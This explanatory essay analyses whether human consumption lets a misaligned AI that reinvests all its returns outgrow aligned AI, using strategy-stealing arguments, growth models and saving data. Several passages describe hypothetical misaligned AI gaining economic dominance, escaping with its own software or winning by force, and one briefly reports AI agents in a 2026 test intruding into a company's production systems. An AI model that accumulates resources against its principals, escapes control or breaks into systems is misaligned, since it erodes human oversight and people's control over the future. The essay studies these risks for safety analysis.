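# Does human consumption slow the growth of aligned AI?

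## What is the worry about human consumption?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their principals (the people they act for) want. Principals want food, houses, medicine and time off, so an aligned AI will spend part of what it earns on providing these. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users do not share, may have nobody to provide for. If it reinvests everything it earns in more machines, it could grow faster than its aligned competitors and gradually come to own most wealth, even if it starts small and never attacks anyone.

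Discussions of this worry usually start by assuming that humans with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources (computers, land, minerals, factories) and a misaligned AI controls 1%. This assumption is favorable to humans. Such a world could come about if alignment mostly worked but somebody still built a misaligned system, by accident or out of malice. If alignment mostly failed, misaligned AI would probably control most of the resources, and how much humans consumed would hardly matter.

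### Why 99% might stay 99%

The reason to expect humans to keep their share comes from game theory, in the researcher Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game, each player chooses an action, and a rule gives each player a share of a fixed prize based on everyone's actions. The game is called "unit-sum" because the shares, none of which is negative, add up to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is also symmetric, meaning that a player's identity doesn't affect their share, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

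Now suppose that 99 of 100 players are humans with aligned AI and the other is a misaligned AI. The misaligned AI chooses a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the humans know this policy, and each of the 99 human players independently draws an action from it. All 100 players are then in the same position, so they have the same expected share. The shares sum to 1, so the misaligned AI expects 1% and the humans together expect 99%. This holds however clever the policy is, because any advantage it gives goes to all 100 players equally, and it holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

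The general theorem covers rivals of other sizes. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as the rival coalition, and every group imitates the rival. Any players left over do as they like. Together with the rival, that makes k groups with equal expected shares. Those shares cannot sum to more than 1, so the rival gets at most 1/k. The majority gets the rest, which is at least (k − 1)/k, or 99% for k = 100. The groups don't need to share a secret plan, which helps because Taylor thinks a small coalition could more easily spy on a large one than the reverse.

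This is a modest result. When a commenter objected that it only gives a majority its proportional share, Taylor agreed and called this unsurprising. The guarantee also rises in steps, so in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can secure no more than half the prize. At 99 to 1 the steps are too small to matter. Taylor did flag the copying as a major problem. In a real economy the right move depends on one's circumstances, so one would have to copy a method for turning one's own circumstances into resources, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour.

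*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) named what the argument needs to hold outside the game. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. "Stealing" is a game theory term and involves no theft or spying. Christiano explained that the aligned AI would find its strategy by whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the post, suggested the name "strategy matching", which would probably be better.

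Flexible influence means resources or power whose final use can be decided later. Money in a savings account is flexible in this sense, unlike a non-refundable plane ticket. An AI example is a data centre that designs drugs this year and could do almost anything else next year. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the very long run, whereas a misaligned AI may have had a fixed goal from the start. The hope is that humans and a misaligned AI would begin in much the same way, by getting energy and computers, staying safe, and leaving decisions about final use for later. Flexible influence keeps a good future possible but does not guarantee one, as Wei Dai pointed out, because its owners could still waste it.

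Christiano proposed the assumption for use in other arguments and was interested in how it could fail. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden grouped the possible failures. Some arise because one goal is easier to pursue than another, for instance because it is easier to check whether an AI is achieving it. Others arise because the world is not unit-sum, and a party can profit by threatening to destroy things. Still others, including consumption, arise because people care about more than long-run influence. They want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the world without going insane, and, in Finnveden's words, "they just have a lot of other preferences".

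### What people want now

Consumption means using resources for what someone wants now, so that the resources no longer produce more resources. A farming family consumes a sack of grain by eating it, and an AI-run company consumes a month of its computing by using it to make films for its owners to enjoy. Reinvestment means using returns to build more productive capital. The family could sow the grain instead, and the company could sell the month of computing and buy chips with the proceeds.

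The same spending can shift from investment to consumption. Medicine for a farmhand is partly an investment while the farm depends on the farmhand's work. Under full automation, where capital can produce what people value without human labour, the same medicine adds nothing to next year's output. It is still worth having, and for the patient it may be the whole point of owning anything. But in a competition to accumulate capital, it counts only as an expense, and so would nearly everything else people do for one another.

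Taylor's game includes none of this. The players divide the prize once, and each wants only a larger share of it. The theorem also proves only that a matching policy exists for the majority, not that people would follow it. A human group that spends a tenth of its income on itself while its rival spends nothing is no longer copying the rival, so the symmetry that gave every player an equal share no longer holds.

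Wei Dai made a related argument to Christiano, that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will inherit the user's mistakes and do worse over the long run than an AI that plans single-mindedly for a distant goal. Christiano replied that the short-term wish he had in mind was something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". People may well ask their AI for that, but they will also ask it for things to consume, such as dinner. Christiano expected people's weaker concern for the far future to give misaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai doubted this and thought even a one-time loss could be large.

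Economists and philosophers have since built the same trade-off into formal models. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated an economy of 100 farms run by a language model. The farms grew hops or barley, traded with each other to make beer, and chose how much beer to send to humans for consumption and how much to invest in expansion. Each round 40 farms died, and the farms that had invested most were most likely to replace them. In one set of runs, every farm began with a written instruction to return at least half its beer to humans. Over 100 rounds, humans received about 14% of the beer. Growth competition does not explain all of that shortfall, because the language model also revised each farm's instructions every round, and notes about which seeds yield best could displace the rule about sharing. In the 99-to-1 case, the aligned systems stay aligned, so the only question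 is whether they are outgrown.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models in isolation how misaligned AI could outgrow aligned AI. AI variants in the model grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share to humans, while a misaligned one leaves nothing. However small that share is, the misaligned variant spreads unless someone penalises it, and the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share to stop it. For example, if aligned systems leave humans 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take a tenth of their resources, the expected penalty is only 5% and the misaligned systems still gain ground. Mohseni states that growth in proportion to resources kept is an assumption, so the result makes the worry precise without showing that AI systems actually grow this way.

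Serving people can also benefit an AI system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an aligned system that spends part of its resources serving humans and a self-directed one that puts everything into copying itself. Systems that share the same software and hardware tend to fail together, and humans can choose to restore the ones that helped them. If people can tell which systems helped, and if the AI cannot restore itself, some amount of service makes up for the resources it uses over the long run. Both conditions seem less likely to hold as AI becomes more capable. While they do hold, not all the time an AI spends on people is lost to growth.

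### A cost that better alignment does not remove

Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the competitive disadvantage of making an AI safe or obedient. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split this disadvantage into two parts. The first comes from having to point an AI at good values at all, which may be hard because pointing an AI at anything is hard, or because goodness is harder to measure than, say, clicks. The second comes from the content of the values. An AI that refuses to lie because its principals think lying is wrong may lose to one that lies freely, even if making it honest took no extra effort.

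Consumption is a cost of that second kind. Even if engineers could align an AI perfectly, for free, and with no loss of speed or skill, its owners would still want homes and holidays, and the AI, being aligned, would provide them. Progress in alignment research does not reduce this spending, and an AI that understood its owners' wishes better might spend more on them. The two costs also affect competition in different ways. A clumsy alignment method lowers what the AI earns from its resources, while consumption diverts part of what it earns.

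Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When a parent hires a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. After full automation, AI could do all the labour while human values still directed it. People would then lose nothing by being slow and expensive workers, but they would still need feeding because they are among the things their own values are about. Carlsmith lists leisure among the goods that hard competition might erode, and mentions the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible weak point.

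His standard example of strategy-stealing pits a utilitarian against an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. A patient utilitarian could wait that long, but most people would want some of the happiness earlier, so they would behave differently from the AI. An agreement to slow down is also harder to reach than in an arms race, where both sides would rather have fewer weapons. If a rival wants a larger share of the future, it benefits whenever humans slow down to enjoy themselves, so it has no obvious reason to slow down too.

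How bad this looks depends heavily on the rival one imagines. Carlsmith is most concerned about what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growth and using up resources for their own sake, with no other goal that needs those resources. He conceded to a questioner that choosing the rival this way is "a little cheat-sy". A misaligned AI that wanted paperclips now would also have to divert resources from growth to make them.

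### What the question takes for granted

Human saving matters only in some futures. First, alignment has to work. If the AI systems people rely on secretly pursue other goals, there is no aligned side whose growth could be compared with the unaligned side's, and more saving would just give those systems more capital.

Both sides must also be able to hold productive resources or seize them. A misaligned AI that can own nothing, and that people can switch off wherever they find it, has no returns to reinvest. The law could allow it to hold resources. Mohseni discusses a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let AIs own property and make contracts. Without such rights, a misaligned AI would have to work through human fronts or break into other people's systems. Lo and Zhao recount that in a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems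 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang notes that official reports do not suggest that the agents used their access to make full copies of themselves. The worry about consumption requires that further step, in which captured resources produce more resources.

Even the 1% figure depends on the assumption that a side's strength is roughly what it owns. But an AI that escaped with a copy of its own software would have know-how worth far more than the machines it was running on.

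Finally, the contest has to stay peaceful, or nearly so, long enough for growth to change the shares. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI, much stronger than humans, that decides whether to trade with them or steal from them. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only part of what humans produce, because it benefits when they keep producing. Humans then survive, but their share depends on how much the AI chooses to take, and saving more might only leave more for it to take.

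Saving would matter even less if an AI could win quickly. If capital doubled every year, which is far faster than any economy has grown, an AI that reinvested everything would add a little over 1% to its holdings in a week. If it started with 1% of the world's capital, it would end the week with about 1.01%. An AI that could win by force in that week would not need that gain, and it would not matter how much the people it defeated had saved.

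## When does consumption slow growth for good, and when does it cost only once?

If the contest between humans and a misaligned AI stays slow and peaceful enough for saving to matter, how much people lose by consuming depends on whether the economy still needs human labour to grow and whether their spending keeps pace with their wealth. Depending on the combination, consumption either leaves people slightly poorer than they might have been or puts them further behind every year.

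### While the economy needs workers

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model is the standard account of an economy that needs both workers and machines. Each year people consume part of what they produce and turn the rest into new machines. The more machines each worker already has, the less another one adds to output. But wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so eventually all of each year's saving goes to replacing worn-out ones. From then on, output per person grows only as fast as technology improves, however much people save.

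Suppose capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) earns a third of all income, and a country doubles the fraction of output it saves. Growth speeds up while the extra capital accumulates, then returns to its old rate. By then the country has about 2.8 times as much capital and 1.4 times as much output as it would otherwise have had. In general, doubling the saving rate eventually multiplies output by 2^(α/(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income. With α = 1/3, the exponent is 1/2, so output is multiplied by √2. A country that halves its saving rate to consume more therefore ends up with a little under 30% less output, but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

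These figures describe a whole economy. The wealth of two owners within it can still diverge, because both earn the same rate of return and the one who saves more buys more machines. Labour limits the damage because it keeps its value. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that when there aren't enough hands to use all the hammers, hammers lose value and hands gain it. An owner who accumulates capital therefore lowers the return on it and raises everyone else's wages. In such an economy, a misaligned AI that saved everything might buy most of the machines and still collect only about a third of total income.

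Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, were answering Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already multiply without more workers, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

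### When machines can build machines

Under full automation, a new robot doesn't need a human worker to operate it. Economists' simplest model of such a world is the "AK" model, in which output equals A times K, the amount of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The millionth robot adds as much output as the first, so the return on saving doesn't fall as capital accumulates.

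The return on capital, r, is A minus wear and tear. If a side reinvests a fraction s of its returns (its saved share), its capital grows at a rate of s × r. With r = 30%, people who reinvest everything get 30% richer each year. If they consume half of their returns every year, they get only 15% richer each year. When capital drives growth, Trammell and Patel write in a discussion of taxes, "a decrease in the saving rate decreases the growth rate". They contrast this with growth from labour-saving technology, where saving less does not lower the long-run growth rate.

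They expect AI to move the economy from the first situation to the second. Trammell and Korinek explain why this could happen even without a sudden breakthrough in robotics. Suppose engineers can build a machine that does everything a worker does, but at ten times the price that would make it worth buying. If wages rise by 2% a year and the machine's price stays the same, it becomes worth buying after about 115 years. If the price fell, this would happen sooner. The economy would avoid the change only if such machines were impossible at any price or wages stopped rising.

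Trammell and Patel were mainly concerned with inequality among people. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agreed that their conclusion follows from their premises but asked why humans would hold the capital. Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending charitable trusts to own more and more of the world. Zvi found it funny that they had considered this possibility for trusts but not for AIs, which would earn the best returns if instructed to. The growth arithmetic is the same whether people, trusts or AIs do the saving.

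Automation also requires investment, which savings have to pay for. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy that invests out of three kinds of income: wages, returns on ordinary capital, and returns on "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but can be bought and multiplied like a machine. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can cut off the savings that were paying for it. "Breakaway" comes when savings from capital and artificial labour alone cover the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, workers who consume more may delay full automation. After it, automation can continue even if workers save nothing.

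Breakaway doesn't require every step of automation to make the economy more productive. Edhan and Hellman find that further automation can strengthen this self-financing even while it lowers total output, because it moves income from workers to machine owners, whose savings pay for the next round of automation. An economy could therefore stop depending on human savers before its growth looked dramatic.

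### Reasons to doubt the change

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) responded to Trammell and Patel's essay by arguing that machines could replace workers easily and still not multiply without limit. They would do so only if each new machine, however many already exist, earned more than depreciation plus the reward savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5% a year. Depreciation includes obsolescence, and the same fast progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI hardware obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn more than 33% of its price every year.

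If machines ever earn less than that, accumulation stops. Capital might by then receive 70 or 80% of all income, but the economy would settle much as it does in Solow's model, and a change in saving would again affect the level of wealth but not its growth rate. Albrecht grants that some kinds of progress make this less likely, such as robots that mine their own materials or build their own replacements cheaply. Nobody has good numbers on whether such progress would be enough to keep accumulation going.

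The objection is strong against high values of r. Since r is the return after wear and tear, an r of 30% on hardware that loses 30% of its value each year means a machine earns 60% of its price annually. But only those who mind waiting require a return beyond wear and tear. A misaligned AI that was indifferent to delay would keep building machines until they earned only enough to cover the cost of replacing them, which is past the point where impatient people would stop.

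The economist Alex Imas raised another doubt, about demand, in a June 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that once people have had enough of what machines make, the return on machines will fall and the rich will have less reason to invest. Patel asked whether one greedy titan of industry who kept wanting more robots would be enough to keep them valuable, and Trammell, who also took part, said yes. A misaligned AI that wanted machines for its own purposes could have the same effect, even without such a person.

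People may also keep paying for things that only humans can provide, such as concerts by human musicians. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) gives an example in which machines can provide up to ten units of happiness and human performers at most one. If machines become plentiful enough and performers do not, people still end up spending almost their whole income on performers, because another concert adds to their happiness when another machine would add hardly anything.

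Trammell doubts that the future will look like this. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People invented cars and smartphones instead. But for the contest with a misaligned AI, what matters is whether making machines still requires human labour, not whether Trammell is right about future spending. His model has separate equations for consumption and capital, and in the capital equation machines build machines with no human help. Their number then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of them that people assign to building more, even if concerts make up most of what people buy.

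The economists Jones and Tonetti expect that it will for quite a while. In their account, production is a chain of tasks, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do are "weak links" that hold back the rest, so automating most tasks helps surprisingly little. In an earlier draft, they calculated that faster growth from automation would make output only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise be. They based the calculation on the history of automation, so these figures would be too low if AI took over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Solow's arithmetic is the better guide while the weak links last.

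In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also criticised forecasts that start from the AK model. It expects AI to bring a step change in the pace of progress, but its forecast differs by orders of magnitude from those of explosive growth.

Even if capital fully replaced workers, production might still need a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Trammell and Korinek work out this case, which is mathematically Solow's model with land in place of labour. Saving more therefore raises output without changing its eventual growth rate, but the rise in output could be much larger. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If land earned 5% and capital the other 95%, the exponent α/(1 − α) would be 19 instead of 1/2, and doubling the saving rate would eventually multiply output by about half a million.

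That is still strictly a one-time gain, but it would take so long to arrive that the side that saved more would grow faster for many years. The AK model is therefore a useful approximation even if its assumption of perfectly steady returns is false, as long as returns fall slowly and the resources last.

### Four ways to spend

Suppose that growth equals s × r, and that humans start with 99% of all capital and a misaligned AI with 1%. Both earn an illustrative 30% a year, compounded continuously, and the AI reinvests everything. The table gives the human share of capital under six spending rules.

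| What humans consume | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of their returns, every year | 91.3% | 52.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% of their returns, every year | 97.9% | 95.7% | 83.1% |
| A fixed amount each year, equal to 3% of starting wealth | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| The same amount at first, rising by 20% a year | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| A tenth of their wealth, once | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
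| A tenth of their wealth, every year | 87.7% | 33.8% | 0.3% |

People who always spend the same fraction of their returns fall behind the AI. If they reinvest 70%, their wealth grows at 21% a year against the AI's 30%. The two sides own equal amounts after 51 years, which is the natural logarithm of 99 (about 4.595) divided by the 0.09 gap in growth rates. After another 51 years, humans own 1%. Reinvesting 90% narrows the gap to three points and delays parity until year 153, but the AI eventually catches up if humans reinvest any fixed fraction below 100%. Higher returns shorten all these times, and a return of 60% a year halves them.

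People would hardly feel poor while this happened. By year 51, those who reinvest 70% have about 45,000 times the wealth they started with, and their yearly consumption has grown by the same factor. But half of the world's wealth is no longer theirs, and they have lost much of their influence over what happens next.

Spending a fixed amount each year is far cheaper. Suppose people consume an amount equal to 3% of their starting wealth every year. A pot that earns 30% a year can pay for this forever if it holds a tenth of their starting wealth. In general, the pot has to be C/r, where C is the yearly amount and r is the return. The other nine tenths can grow as fast as the AI's capital, as if humans had started with 89.1 against the AI's 1, and the human share settles at 98.9%. A higher return helps here, since at 60% a pot half the size would be enough. At a 30% return, people would have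 to consume 29.7% of their starting wealth every year to end up level with the AI.

In the first year, these people consume a tenth of their returns, just like those who reinvest 90%. The two groups diverge later only because those who reinvest 90% raise their spending as they get richer, while these people don't.

Consumption can rise a good deal before it does serious damage. Consumption that starts at C and grows at a rate g below r costs C/(r − g). Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labour-saving technology in the developed world at about 2% a year. Spending that starts at 3% of wealth and grows at that rate costs 10.7% of starting wealth, barely more than spending that never grows. If it grows by 20% a year, which would be a huge improvement in living standards, it costs 30%, and humans still keep 98.6% of the total.

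If spending grows 27% a year, the cost reaches 100%. Wealth also grows 27% a year when people reinvest 90% of their returns, so spending that starts at 3% of wealth and grows at this rate is the same as always spending a tenth of returns. People who spend a fixed fraction of their returns have in effect committed everything they own to consumption, even though they haven't consumed it yet.

The fourth possibility is to divide the wealth once. People put part of it into a fund that permanently reinvests everything, and they use the rest as they like. If they set aside 90% and spend the other 10% immediately, they finish with 98.9% of the total, the same as the people on a fixed budget. Even a fund with a tenth of human wealth would start at 9.9 against the AI's 1 and eventually hold 91%.

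This works only if people don't repeat the division. If they pool everything they own every January and spend a tenth of it, the ratio of human to AI wealth is multiplied by 0.9 each year, and after 44 years the AI is ahead. Spending a tenth of their wealth every year amounts to spending a fixed fraction of returns.

US law has a similar effect on charitable foundations, because it generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would be close to meaningless in a fully automated world, because returns would be many times higher. A foundation earning 30% would indeed still grow by 25% a year. But a rival earning the same return and spending nothing would grow five percentage points faster, whatever the return was, and a lead of 99 to 1 over it would disappear in 92 years. The requirement typically doesn't apply to trusts, so a trust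 would suit a set-aside fund better.

### What an AI that maximised human welfare would do

People might ask an aligned AI to manage their wealth instead of choosing a spending rule themselves. If its goal is to make their lives go as well as possible, now and in the future, it has to decide whether to spend each dollar on them today or invest it and spend more on them later. Waiting earns the return r, but two things count against it. The first is the discount rate, which is how fast concern for a benefit falls as it is delayed. The second is that people will be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less for them.

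Economists measure this second effect with a number, θ. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar is worth about θ% less to them. If θ = 2, a person who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much benefit from an extra dollar.

Suppose an AI has θ = 2 and no discount rate, so it cares about people in a thousand years as much as people today. If it lets people's consumption grow by 15% a year, consumption doubles every 4.6 years. In that time, a dollar invested at 30% becomes four dollars, but each is worth a quarter as much to people who are twice as rich. Waiting to spend the dollar therefore neither helps nor hurts, and the AI has no reason to change its plan. People would benefit from investing more if consumption grew more slowly than 15%, and from spending sooner if it grew faster.

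In general, the two sides balance when r equals the discount rate plus θ times the growth rate of consumption, so consumption grows at a rate of (r − discount rate)/θ. With a return of 30%, a discount rate of 1% and θ = 2, that rate is (30% − 1%)/2, or 14.5%. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Trammell and Korinek use it to study whether people would save too little to keep an automated economy accelerating.

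Wealth also grows at 14.5%. The AI's planned spending grows more slowly than r, so it costs C/(r − g). The AI sets C so that this cost equals everything people own, because it sees no value in wealth that is never spent. Consumption starts at 15.5% of wealth a year, slightly more than half of the returns. A misaligned AI that reinvested everything would catch up in just under 30 years, sooner than under the crude rule of spending 30% of returns.

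Making the aligned AI perfectly patient barely helps. With a discount rate of zero, wealth grows at 15% instead of 14.5%, and parity comes about a year later. The AI spends early mainly because later people will be much richer, and patience doesn't change that. When θ is above 1, a perfectly patient AI reinvests a fraction 1/θ of its returns, however high they are. For θ = 2, that fraction is half.

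If θ were as low as 1, doubling someone's consumption would only halve the value of an extra dollar, and the growth rate would be r minus the discount rate. With a 1% discount rate, the growth rate would be 29%, and the misaligned AI would need about 460 years to catch up. Patience would be what matters in this case, because the discount rate would account for the whole gap between r and the growth rate. If θ were below 1, a sufficiently patient AI would never spend anything, because it would always do better by postponing consumption further.

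New inventions affect which value of θ is realistic. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Trammell imagined people in the Mongol Empire's successor states who could consume nothing but horses. Five horses are better than one, but no number of horses would give them what an ordinary American has today. When people can buy only more of the same things, extra wealth soon stops mattering much. New goods can keep extra wealth valuable, and an AI that expects much better goods in future has more reason to save for them. In the June interview, Patel noted that a technological breakthrough may also have the opposite effect, by producing something that people want to buy immediately.

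Some human goals have a θ close to zero. Forethought gives the example of a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and who could turn capital into happy artificial minds. If each new mind counts as much as the one before, each extra unit of capital is worth as much as the last. An AI serving this person would keep reinvesting everything as long as the return exceeded the discount rate, and so would a misaligned AI that valued every paperclip equally.

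At the other extreme, the benefit of consumption may approach a ceiling. Then θ rises as people get richer, and the growth rate that is best for them falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find that falling saving could stop an automated economy from accelerating only if θ rises fast enough. People who already have nearly everything would reinvest less because the AI in this calculation cares only about their consumption, so it has no better use for the money than raising that consumption slightly. If people also wanted to keep their influence over the long run, having enough would lead them to reinvest more, since they could live very well on a fixed amount and leave the rest to grow.

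## Which side would consume more?

Once machines can build machines, an owner's capital grows at a rate of s × r, where s is the fraction of returns reinvested and r is the rate of return. The contest therefore depends on the fraction that people and a misaligned AI would each reinvest. The evidence on people comes from those who earn wages and retire, in an economy that still needs their work, so only some of it applies to a fully automated economy.

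### What people save now

Americans saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Households in the euro area saved 14.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eurostat's *Household real income per capita slightly increases* (2026). If people saved the same shares of their returns on AI capital, and those returns were the illustrative 30%, a misaligned AI that started with 1% of all capital and reinvested everything would catch up with American-style savers in 16 years and with European-style savers in 18.

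Household figures leave out companies, which keep part of their profits and invest them for their owners. Banque de France's *Euro area economic and financial developments by institutional sector* (2026) puts net saving for the whole euro area economy, including companies and governments, at €902 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, or 7.0% of income. Net saving is measured after wear and tear, so it is a better match for s. But most of that income is wages. If capital earned a third of the income and all the saving came out of that third, owners would be reinvesting 21% of their returns, and the AI would catch up in 19 years. The 21% is probably too high, since workers save too.

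A falling saving rate doesn't always mean that people are getting richer more slowly. Marketplace's *GDP is up 3.4%, but the savings rate is down* (2026) describes Americans saving less during a summer of solid growth, when much of the wealth that cushioned higher-income spenders came from AI-driven stock gains. Official statistics don't count rising share prices as income. If someone's shares gain $100,000 and they spend an extra $5,000, they appear to be saving less, even though they end the year $95,000 richer than if neither had happened.

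### Do richer people save more?

People whom AI makes rich might save more than the average household does today, because rich people generally save more. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) used three US household surveys and found saving rates that ranged from zero in the poorest fifth of households to more than 25% in the richest fifth. People save more in unusually good years to prepare for worse ones, so the economists also sorted households by signs of long-run income, such as education and earnings in other years, and the rich still saved more. Age doesn't explain the gap either. The top tenth of earners within a single generation save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*.

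The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2014) estimated that the richest 1% of American families saved about 35% of their income, while the bottom 90% saved roughly nothing. An AI that reinvested everything would catch up with even the richest 1% in 24 years.

It is also doubtful that making everyone richer would turn everyone into that kind of saver. Dynan and colleagues point out that the overall saving rate did not rise over a century in which incomes grew dramatically, as it should have if a high income were enough to make people thrifty. Perhaps people save more when they are richer than their neighbours. If so, AI could multiply everyone's income by a hundred without changing saving rates much.

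How much people consume depends heavily on why they save. Dynan and colleagues simulated two households, with incomes of about $15,000 and $79,000, through working life and old age. In the simplest version, both saved 12.5% of their income while young and spent those savings in retirement. Under full automation nobody has wages to lose at 65, so this reason to save would mostly disappear. The simulation matched real behaviour better once it included job and health risks, a safety net that guaranteed $10,000 of consumption, and a wish to leave money to heirs. The poorer household then saved nothing while young, and the richer one saved 18.3%. People living on AI capital would presumably worry less about jobs and medical bills. The wish to leave a bequest could survive, and it is more useful in a long contest because it has no obvious upper limit.

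Economists also disagree about how much of the saving at the top is deliberate. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) discusses a study of Norwegian tax records in which Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik separated active saving (money people set aside out of income) from capital gains (rises in the price of what they already own). Rich Norwegians did not set aside a larger fraction of their income than other people, and they accumulated more only because their assets rose in price.

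Llanes and colleagues got a different answer for the United States. They took households aged 48 to 62 in a 2022 survey that deliberately includes many very rich people, and divided each household's wealth, including pensions, by its estimated lifetime earnings. The ratio was around 0.25 across the bottom 60% of earners and 1.01 among the top 2%. Without unsold capital gains, it fell to about 0.20 for the bottom 60% and 0.71 for the top 2%, so gains explain less than half of the difference.

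Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams ranked people. The Norwegian study ranked families by wealth, which groups people who became rich by saving with people who inherited. In comparisons of families of similar age, the wealthiest of those aged 30 to 59 did set aside more. Active saving dropped at the very top among people in their twenties and dipped there among those over 60, which Llanes and colleagues attribute to heirs and affluent retirees. The young heirs are a discouraging precedent because they are the group most like people who would receive AI wealth without having worked or saved for it.

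The Norwegian result also suggests, more encouragingly, that people can accumulate a great deal just by not selling. A company that earns 30% on its capital might pay shareholders 3 points of that and put the other 27 into new machines. Shareholders who spent all their dividends but never sold their stock would have a saved share of 90%, enough to stay ahead of the misaligned AI for a century and a half.

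Americans already commonly hold on to assets that have gained value. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) estimates that the effective tax rate on capital gains is only 5%, because owners sell so few of these assets. The tax may encourage them to hold, since they generally owe it only when they sell. But a share price can rise because investors have become more optimistic, without the company building any new machines, and only the profits that a company reinvests count towards s.

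### What people do with a windfall

Lottery winners get rich suddenly, as people might if AI capital became very valuable. *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) studied more than 20,000 prizes won between 1994 and 2006 by Norwegian households that won only once. Norway records what each household earns and owns, so the economists could calculate spending as income minus saving. About 70% of Norwegian adults bet with the state lottery company, and winners looked much like everyone else before they won.

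The average household spent about half of its prize in the calendar year it won, and about 90% within five years. The first figure is rather uncertain, ranging from 35% to 71% depending on how the economists treated extreme cases. Winners of less than about $2,000 tended to spend the whole prize within the year, while winners of more than about $8,300 spent slightly under half. These figures count the price of a new car as spent on the day of purchase, even though its owner can use it for years. That is the right way to count for the contest with a misaligned AI, because a family car can't be used to build more machines.

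These prizes were tiny compared with the fortunes people might get from AI. The study left out prizes above $150,000, and winners spent a smaller fraction of larger prizes, so the fraction might be much lower for a prize of $100 million. Winners also put most of what they didn't spend at first into bank deposits, and a 30% return would give them a far better reason to delay spending than deposit interest did. Results also vary between lotteries: Fagereng and colleagues mention a Dutch one in which households won €12,500 and hardly changed their spending.

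Even if people once spent on the Norwegian scale, the remaining tenth of their capital, fully reinvested, would stay well ahead of the AI's. The danger is that AI capital pays out a new windfall every year. People who spent 90% of each year's returns would fall level with the AI after 17 years. The Norwegians' spending returned to normal within five years, but they had wages to live on. People without wages would have to live on whatever capital they had left.

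### Do wants run out?

People might save more once they had everything they wanted. Some have long hoped that selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since a person can use only so many houses. On this view, if everyone became vastly richer, most resources would eventually go to aims that can absorb any amount, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, because hardly anyone would have another use for them.

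Household budgets so far give little support to the idea that people spend a smaller share on themselves as they get richer. The median American household spent about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019, and most of the rest on itself. Americans are many times richer than their ancestors were, but it isn't obvious that they give away a larger fraction. Optimists can answer that a few centuries of growth are weak evidence of what people would want after a million years of it.

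A million years is far too late to affect the contest with a misaligned AI, though. People who reinvested 4.1% of their returns would be only about 22% richer when the AI caught up with them. Those who reinvested 35% would be about twelve times richer, roughly the kind of increase for which there is already historical evidence. If wants run out only at thousands of times today's wealth, people would already have to be good savers to become that rich before the AI caught up.

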